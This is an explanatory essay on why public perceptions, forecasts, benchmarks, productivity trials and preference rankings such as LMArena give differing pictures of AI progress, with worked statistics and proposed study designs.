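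People who use coding agents all day may have a skewed view of AI too, although Karpathy's account could suggest that they see it accurately and everyone else is out of date. Their work suits AI unusually well, and most people who found the agents useless have stopped paying for them.

Suppose 1,000 people try a paid agent for a month, and each gives it the same number of tasks. The agent completes 80% of the tasks from the 200 programmers in the group and 30% of the tasks from the other 800 people. Afterwards, 90% of the programmers keep their subscriptions, but only 10% of the others do.

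| | People | Share of their tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who tried the agent | 1,000 | 40% |
| Those who kept paying | 260 | 65% |
| Those who stopped | 740 | 31% |

Even if both groups describe their experience accurately, the subscribers could lead an office manager to expect too much of the agent, and those who left could lead a programmer to expect too little.

Experienced users also learn which requests to avoid and how to word the rest, so they see fewer failures than newcomers do with the same model. They may forget how much of this success depends on their own skill. Their results can show what a system can do at best, but their impressions are a poor guide to how reliably it works for ordinary users.

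Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China, Nigeria and a few other countries, more than 80% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust in it was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half said they did so, and 40% to 48% trusted it. Use and opinion are hard to separate, because people may come to trust AI by using it or use it because they already trust it. Part of the difference between countries may also come from the online samples, which in Nigeria overrepresented educated city dwellers.

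A better way to test Karpathy's explanation would be to give a random half of a group free access to a leading paid system for a few months, then ask everyone the same questions about what AI can do. Because chance would decide who got access, a difference between the two halves' answers would have to come from the access.

### Do academic papers test outdated models?

People with little experience of AI may also get an outdated picture of it from published research. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how far the models in academic papers were behind the best ones available. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research publications, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models or products such as ChatGPT, and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept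 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in areas such as medicine, law, education, coding or scientific reasoning.

To measure the lag, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scale is set so that GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from the score of the best model available at the time of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers.

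The median gap was 10.45 points. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the gap equals roughly ten months of progress. But this result depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers whose full text the audit could search gave a test date. For papers without one, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The table shows the gap under other assumptions, converted into months at 12.5 points a year.

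| When testing took place | Median gap in ECI points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 14.84 | 14 |
| 180 days before | 10.45 | 10 |
| 365 days before | 3.83 | 4 |
| Only papers that state the date | 3.52 | 3 |

The 180 days are roughly the time between a paper's submission and its publication. Researchers finish their tests before they submit, so for journal articles the real test date is probably earlier and the gap smaller than 10.45. Papers that state a date suggest the same, but they are not typical, because medical papers state one far more often than coding papers do. Researchers may be only a few months behind when they choose their models.

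For readers, though, the delay in publication matters as much as the researchers' choice of model. A doctor who reads a paper the day it appears wants to know how the model it tested compares with the models she could use that day, and the first row of the table shows this better. The gap keeps growing in the years after publication, while other papers continue to cite the result.

The gap has widened by about 4 points a year, and it widened under every assumption about dates. The audit may exaggerate some of the oldest cases. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the strongest model appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 mentioned GPT-3.5 or GPT-3 by name. Most of the others mentioned only "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as a model from June 2023. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead interpreted the name according to the date, the overall median fell only to 9.01.

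The audit shows less about whether researchers got the best performance from the models they tested. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether the mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts mentioned whether the model had any. These figures measure what researchers reported, and a paper that doesn't mention the settings may have used the best ones. To illustrate how much settings could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor describe nine successive downgrades that take a score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, from 80.8% to 9.9%. But only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements, and all three also switch to an older model, so the drop is not an estimate of the effect of settings alone.

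About half of the abstracts (52.5%) stated their conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested. DeepSeek classified only about 42% this way, but Gringras and Salahshoor raised the figure after coding 231 papers by hand and finding that DeepSeek had missed about a quarter of such claims. Using only one author's coding would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose was used. General conclusions became more common over time. Some may be fair, because a paper that tested a dozen leading models has better grounds for one than a paper that tested a single cheap model, but the audit counts both the same way.

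The audit found no sign that papers reporting failures had tested weaker models than papers reporting successes. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Favourable papers also test outdated models, so a positive 2025 paper on GPT-4 may make current systems look worse than they are.

In fields where a human comparison would be expected, 8.9% of papers had the worst combination of problems: they tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, used weak settings or did not report them, made no comparison with humans, and drew a conclusion about AI in general. Under a looser definition that requires only the missing comparison or the general conclusion, the share was 36.8%.

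Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments with newer models, so they can't tell which conclusions would change. A 2026 model might still fail a task that a 2024 model failed. Their search missed around 40% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas where they checked, and they relied on one language model to classify nearly everything. They did not measure what readers believed after reading an abstract. They suggest that authors add two sentences to every paper, stating the exact model version, the level of capability their claim is about, and whether reasoning was on.

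### How to measure a perception gap

A perception gap is the difference between what people believe a system can do and what tests show, on the same question. To measure it, researchers need to name a task, a system and the conditions, and ask people to estimate the success rate. For example, they could ask, "Suppose 100 customers each email an airline to move a flight by one day. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 handles each email once, with access to the booking system and no human help. How many will it get right?"

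The researchers then run that agent on 100 such emails. If people's average answer is 60 and the agent gets 90 right, people underestimate it by 30 points. With only 100 runs, though, the agent's true success rate could be from about 82% to 95%, so the underestimate could be from about 22 to 35 points, before counting any uncertainty in the survey.

Leaving out any part of the question makes the answers hard to interpret. If the question mentions only "AI", a respondent may think of the free voice assistant while the researchers test the best coding agent, and a large gap could appear between belief and test results even though nobody is wrong. If the question is whether the agent "can" change bookings, two people who both expect it to succeed half the time may give opposite answers.

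Many people may not know which AI model they have used, because a voice mode or a router selected it for them. Stanford HAI warns that surveys of how often people use AI count only the times they recognise it. Researchers can avoid these problems by showing respondents the product before asking about it.

The same survey could include separate questions about what a system does reliably and what it can do at best. People might be right that a free chatbot often makes mistakes with ordinary requests but not know what a leading agent can do with a large budget. Averaging the two answers would hide this difference.

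Averaging over tasks can hide errors as well. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with school mathematics, people's predictions for ChatGPT 3.5 were almost exactly right on average, but about 10 points too high on the easiest problems and about 15 too low on the hardest. Researchers should therefore report both the average gap, which shows whether people are too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, and the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, which shows how far off they are on a typical task. For the easiest and hardest problems together, these are about −2.5 and 12.5 points.

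The choice of tasks can determine the result. Researchers will probably find that people expect too much of AI if the tasks are all riddles like the car wash question, and too little if they are all hard mathematics. To avoid this, researchers can draw tasks at random from real requests, as the airline's engineers did. They also need to run the test at about the same time as the survey, since a company can replace a model within weeks.

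### Why polls on trust and worry measure something else

Most polls about AI measure people's hopes and fears. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries reported by Stanford HAI, 52% of respondents said products that use AI made them nervous, and 59% said such products had more benefits than drawbacks. No test of an AI system could show that these answers are wrong. Nor does being nervous about AI show what someone believes it can do, since she may think it is good enough to take her job or bad enough to get her diagnosis wrong.

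The Decoder uses the term "perception gap" for the finding that 73% of American AI experts, but only 23% of the public, view AI's effect on the job market positively. The finding compares the two groups' opinions with each other rather than with test results. Experts and the public could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about who will benefit from it.

The article also changes the question slightly. According to Stanford HAI, Pew Research Center asked how AI would affect the way people do their jobs over the next 20 years, not how it would affect the job market. Someone can expect AI to make work better and also to leave fewer people in work. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, 39% of the experts expected fewer and 19% expected more.

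These answers also predate many of the systems discussed here. Pew surveyed the public in August 2024 and the experts between August and October of that year, although a finding from the surveys spread in 2026. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences, and they may have had professional reasons for optimism.

### What forecasts reveal

Forecasts come closer to showing a perception gap, because events can prove them wrong. Stanford HAI compares 68 forecasts by experts and the public from a Forecasting Research Institute panel. On questions about capabilities, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, the experts' median forecast of AI's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2030 was 25 points higher than the public's. But the public thought AI was more likely than experts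 did to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open problems with a million-dollar prize.

Some of the other forecasts in the comparison aren't about ability. For example, experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%, but how much people use AI at work also depends on prices, rules and habits. (The chapter's summary gives the experts' figure as 80%, which its text and chart contradict.)

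The survey questions that most closely match a measured capability are about METR's time horizons, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) to predict the longest task, in human working time, that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. It also asked when a model would first reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours.

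| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| First 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

When the survey opened, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. That passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year almost eight months early and was only about 20 minutes short of the experts' median, so the public was hardly further off than the experts on this question.

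The groups differed much more about the longer term. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would reach eight hours in under ten months, early in 2027. All three groups expected it to take longer, and the public expected it to take a decade longer. The groups may be right if progress slows, and METR's estimates for the best models are also uncertain.

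The public's two answers are also an odd combination, since they imply that the record would double in about eight months and then take more than ten years to grow from three hours to eight. Some people may have expected an obstacle, or found it hard to think about an unfamiliar measure that grows exponentially. The two medians may also come from different people, so perhaps no respondent held both views.

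Even if recorded accurately, these forecasts would not show what people believe AI can do now, because a forecast combines a belief about present ability with a belief about the speed of progress. One person may think that today's best model can handle 20-minute tasks and that progress is very fast, while another thinks it can handle two-hour tasks and that progress has almost stopped. Both could forecast three hours for the end of the year, though only the second is roughly right about the present. If the survey told respondents that the record was 1.5 hours, their answers are even weaker evidence of what they would have guessed without being told.

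Experts' answers can't substitute for a test either. The public expected slower progress than the experts did on most questions, but that doesn't prove the public underestimates AI, because the experts can also be wrong. AI progress nearly overtook their own forecast for the end of 2026 within weeks. If both groups' estimates are too low, the difference between them understates the public's error, and where the public is right and the experts are wrong, it makes the public look mistaken.

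Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment avoids both problems, because participants predicted results that the researchers already had. It was about ChatGPT 3.5, so it can't show what the public believes about current systems. But the same method would work with any task that a program can score, and researchers could use it to compare people who have only used a free chatbot with people who use coding agents every day. If Karpathy is right, the first group should underestimate the best agents, especially on technical work. The second group might overestimate how well a free chatbot answers an ordinary question.

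## Why benchmarks and everyday use give different pictures of progress

Someone who uses the best available model every day may feel that the models have hardly changed in a year, even if benchmark scores have risen steeply. This can happen for four main reasons. Benchmarks contain different tasks from everyday requests. Scoring programs use different criteria for success than users do. In everyday use, a person does part of the work. Older models already handled many everyday tasks so well that little room for improvement remained.

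### Different tasks, scored differently

A benchmark task has to be precise enough for a program to score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company can train a model on any task that precise, so scores may rise faster than performance on work that is harder to specify. Benchmarks can also make a system look worse than it is. An agent may fail a test because a website limited its number of requests, an obstacle that a person at work could remove in a minute.

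Scoring rules can reward behaviour that users don't want. Kapoor and colleagues mention that always guessing raises a model's scores on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting doctors. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, each with four options, and the benchmark counts only correct answers. If the model admits that it doesn't know the other 40, it scores 60%. If it guesses, it gets about ten more right and scores about 70%, but it also gives about 30 wrong answers that could mislead a doctor.

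Users also care about things that most benchmarks don't measure, such as the time they spend explaining a request and checking the answer. A new model that is slightly more accurate but writes reports twice as long may seem worse to them than the old one.

### When the tasks are already too easy

Suppose a user's tasks go from a 97% success rate with an old model to 99% with a new one. The new model fails a third as often. But if she gives it ten tasks a week, this means one failure about every ten weeks instead of one every three, and she is unlikely to notice. To detect the change reliably, she would have to record the result of every task. The number of tasks she needs with each model is approximately

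n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For success rates of 97% and 99%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 760 tasks per model. At ten tasks a week, she would need almost a year and a half with each model, and the company would probably have replaced both by then.

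A user whose model already succeeds on 97% of her tasks would struggle to notice even a perfect replacement, because her success rate could rise by only three points. Detecting that improvement would take roughly 250 tasks per model. If her tasks were harder and the success rate rose from 60% to 80%, about 80 tasks per model would be enough. A company that handles 10,000 easy requests a day would easily detect a rise from 97% to 99%, because its failures would fall from about 300 a day to 100.

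Scores on a hard benchmark can rise sharply over the same period. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Testing each model on five problems would reveal a difference that large about 95% of the time.

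The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and the corrected version that Epoch AI published in June 2026 has 43. The correction fixed errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. Such errors can lower scores, but they can't explain this rise. Even if every correct answer to 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a score of 5% on the whole set would be equivalent to only about 9% on the sound problems.

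The user's impression and the benchmark can both be accurate, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to solve problems like these. Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once they become too easy. Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated, so it can't distinguish Astra from a model that is better at mathematics.

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. The router that chose which model answered each question broke down for part of the first day, and Sam Altman said this made GPT-5 seem much dumber than it was. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o, whose manner many people liked, but soon brought it back for paying users. Some commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling, and people worried about AI's risks feared that governments would believe those commentators.

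The measured trends didn't show a stall. In METR's January 2026 table, the 50% time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released less than six months later. Even with the largest reduction from METR's later correction, GPT-5's horizon would be nearly three times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a less dramatic picture. The best score rose from 142.3 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 with GPT-5, a rate of about 12 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the trend since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, almost twice the earlier rate. The rate from o1 to GPT-5 was therefore slightly below the recent trend but well above the older one. The best score has since risen to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

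GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, but about two-thirds of that gain had already come with o1. People who expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 may have been comparing GPT-5 with models released after GPT-4, and so saw only the last part of the improvement.

Users had good reason to complain about the product that week, because a broken router lowers the performance people can count on, however capable the model behind it is. But their complaints were weak evidence about how quickly the best models were improving.

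### What happens when people use the model

A model that answers a question well on its own may be much less helpful to someone who has to explain the problem to it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

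When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. Participants sometimes left out important symptoms, and they didn't always adopt a correct suggestion. The models are now old, and a newer one might ask more of the right questions. But a higher score on a medical examination would not by itself show that patients get better advice.

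*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison using 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Each participant chatted with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, without knowing which, and earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

| | GPT-4o's average lead over Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|
| Models alone, free to answer in their own words | 25 points |
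| People who could use the chatbot straight away | 9 points |
| People who first tried the question themselves | 5 points |

Someone who switched from the weaker model to the stronger one would therefore have seen at most about a third of the improvement in the models' own scores. Chang and colleagues found two reasons. People's messages were often less clear than the full text of the question, which made a strong model less accurate. People also caught some of the chatbot's mistakes, which narrowed the gap because Llama, the weaker model, made more of them.

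Benchmark results differ from everyday use partly because of the answer format. Evaluators commonly run MMLU by having the model reply with a single letter. Accuracy measured that way differed by an average of 21 points from the accuracy people achieved with the same model. When the model could answer freely, still without a person involved, the difference fell to 10 points.

The remaining gap also varied from question to question. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if people had matched the model's success rate on every question. Benchmarking the model alone therefore did not reliably predict which questions people would get right. However, the participants were answering exam questions for small bonuses and may have tried less hard than they would with a problem of their own.

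### Do programmers work faster with AI?

People can also be wrong about whether a system helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR tested this with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on nearly every task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

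The tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers a 38% reduction.

If surveyed, these developers would have said that AI was making them faster, but the trial found that it slowed them down. One likely reason for such errors is that developers who finish a task with AI never see how long it would have taken without it. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown may be specific to experts working on large, mature projects with strict standards. They also say it doesn't show that later models would slow the same people down.

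METR started a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

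Both newer intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these figures. More developers refused to take part this time because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand.

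Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The total saving is 20%. If developers keep half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, it contains only 20 of those tasks along with the other 60, and the measured saving drops to 12.5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken. These problems will get worse as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

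METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how AI changed their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The two can differ because AI also leads people to do things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though she had little need for one.

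Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, many of whom knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

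METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven employees' work with Claude Code. The estimates ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they gave the agent. METR treats these as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people choose tasks that AI does well and spend time on other work that doesn't involve it.

### More code, but not much more software

Records of what programmers produce don't depend on anyone's memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before merging. The company paid for AI tools without limits, and the study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

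By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Not all of this increase came from AI. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods suggested average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that those methods miss part of a gain that grows as people keep using the tools.

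With the extra code, each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, and the company moved much of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly level, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But reversals don't capture every defect, or code that will be hard to maintain. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and AI fees per pull request rose more than tenfold.

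He and colleagues also tested whether output jumped when new Claude models came out. As a check, they tried an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model had appeared, and found an effect as large as those of the real releases. Output was rising steadily as developers used the tools more, so any date during the rise looked like a turning point. Even with more than two years of records, they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice. Someone judging a new model from memory has much less evidence to work with.

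In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the extra code through to the software people use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

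| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Progress looks revolutionary when measured by lines of code but modest when measured by new versions of programs. The researchers explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human review, testing and planning.

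To see what this implies, suppose that code, C, and human effort, H, have equal weight in producing a release, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI raises C to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because the human part would still limit output. The equal weights are an assumption, but such a limit exists whenever the elasticity is below 1.

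Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps generally increased, though by different amounts, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so it can't rule out large benefits inside firms.

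### What preference rankings measure

LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, combines some features of a benchmark with some of everyday use. A visitor types any request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings, R, with the Bradley–Terry model, which also takes into account how strong each opponent was:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

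A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. Because people choose their own requests, the ranking covers questions that have no single correct answer, such as how to word an apology. Hiding the models' names also prevents people from voting for a brand. But a vote shows only which answer someone preferred after reading both. The voter may not know whether medical advice was correct or whether a plan would have worked.

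Strong models are hard to tell apart on easy requests. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 75% of user votes on hard requests, but 80% of all requests are so easy that the votes split evenly. It then wins 55% of votes overall, which gives it a lead of 35 points on the Elo rating scale, compared with 191 if only hard requests counted. If users prefer the weaker model's style and give it 60% of the votes on easy requests, the stronger model wins 47% overall and ranks lower.

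The organisers have tried to correct for both problems. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how they scored requests for difficulty and ranked models separately on the hardest ones. A newer category includes only the hardest requests from expert users, and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* recommends it for telling the leading models apart. That analysis also uses style control, which adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting. LMArena also examined emotional tone after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. These adjustments can remove only the effects of features that someone has thought to measure, and some users may reasonably prefer a clear layout or a friendly tone.

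Companies can also influence the ranking by choosing what to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that LMArena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, by chance. New votes would gradually correct that error, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of a version that is better at winning votes and no better at anything else.

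Something similar happened with Llama 4. LMArena said that Meta had not made it clear enough that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then changed its rules.

Large companies also receive more of LMArena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. When the researchers increased the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and they disclose this. Their criticisms apply to the rules as of early 2025.

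*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) draws the broader conclusion from this work that preference rankings measure how persuasive typical users find answers, not performance in long tasks with real consequences. The point about long tasks is fair, since most votes follow a short exchange. But the claim about persuasiveness goes too far, because a voter who runs the code in both answers, or who knows the subject well, is judging more than that.

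### The case for each measure

Benchmarks give every system the same tasks under the same conditions. Anyone with access to the tasks and the model can repeat the test, change one setting and see what difference it makes. OpenAI used this approach to show that changing two settings, without changing the model, tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3. In everyday use, a company can't rerun its last six months with an older model to find out how much the new one contributed.

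Everyday experience reflects what people want to achieve and how much time and effort it takes. A lawyer may stop using a chatbot because checking its citations takes longer than finding them herself, which an accuracy score would not show. Users also come across problems that nobody thought to test for, such as an agent failing after a colleague renames a folder.

Each kind of evidence also has failings that the other can help to correct. A benchmark may contain faulty items, leak into training data or become too easy. It may also cover only work that a program can score, unlike an open-world evaluation. Personal experience rarely gives a fair comparison, because people change their tasks, get better at using the tools and may not know which model they have. METR's trial shows that even experts can be wrong about whether the tools make them faster. Records such as commits avoid errors of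 memory, but they cover what is easy to count, and employees may produce more of it once it becomes a target.

### Testing old and new systems on the same work

A paired comparison can combine the control of a benchmark with the tasks of everyday use. Suppose an airline's staff use an AI system to answer customers, and the airline wants to know whether a new version is better. Its researchers draw requests at random from the staff's normal work before anyone knows which system will handle each one, so nobody can exclude requests that suit a particular system.

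Every employee then uses both systems for equal time, in random order and through the same interface, with the systems' names hidden. Comparing each employee's results on the two systems keeps differences in skill between employees from being mistaken for differences between the systems. An employee would remember a request she had already handled, so each request goes to two employees, one using the old system and the other using the new one.

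People who don't know which system was used compare each final booking with the correct one, and record how long the booking took and how much harm any mistake would have caused. Before learning the results, the employees say which system they think was better and by how much. The airline can then compare their impressions with the measured difference on the same work.

Testing both systems on the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed, depending on how the failures overlap. If success rises from 97% to 99% and the new system fails only on requests that the old one also failed, about 390 requests are enough. If the two systems' failures are unrelated, the airline needs about 770, no fewer than with separate sets of requests. Differences between employees also add noise. The researchers can add more hard requests, where an improvement is easier to see, as long as they report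 those results separately or give them less weight in the overall average.

This design avoids METR's biggest difficulty, because nobody has to work without AI, but employees may recognise a system by its style or speed. The researchers should therefore ask them to guess which one they are using and check whether the guesses are better than chance. The old version also has to remain available, and a two-week test could miss gains that come with practice, which were still growing after nine months in the study by He and colleagues.

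The results could also explain a disagreement about progress. If the checkers find fewer mistakes but the employees notice no difference, the improvement is probably too small for any one employee to notice. If the employees prefer the new system but it makes as many mistakes and saves no time, they may be responding to its style. If the new system does much better on the hard requests but the same on the rest, people who mostly handle easy requests can be right that little has changed for them.
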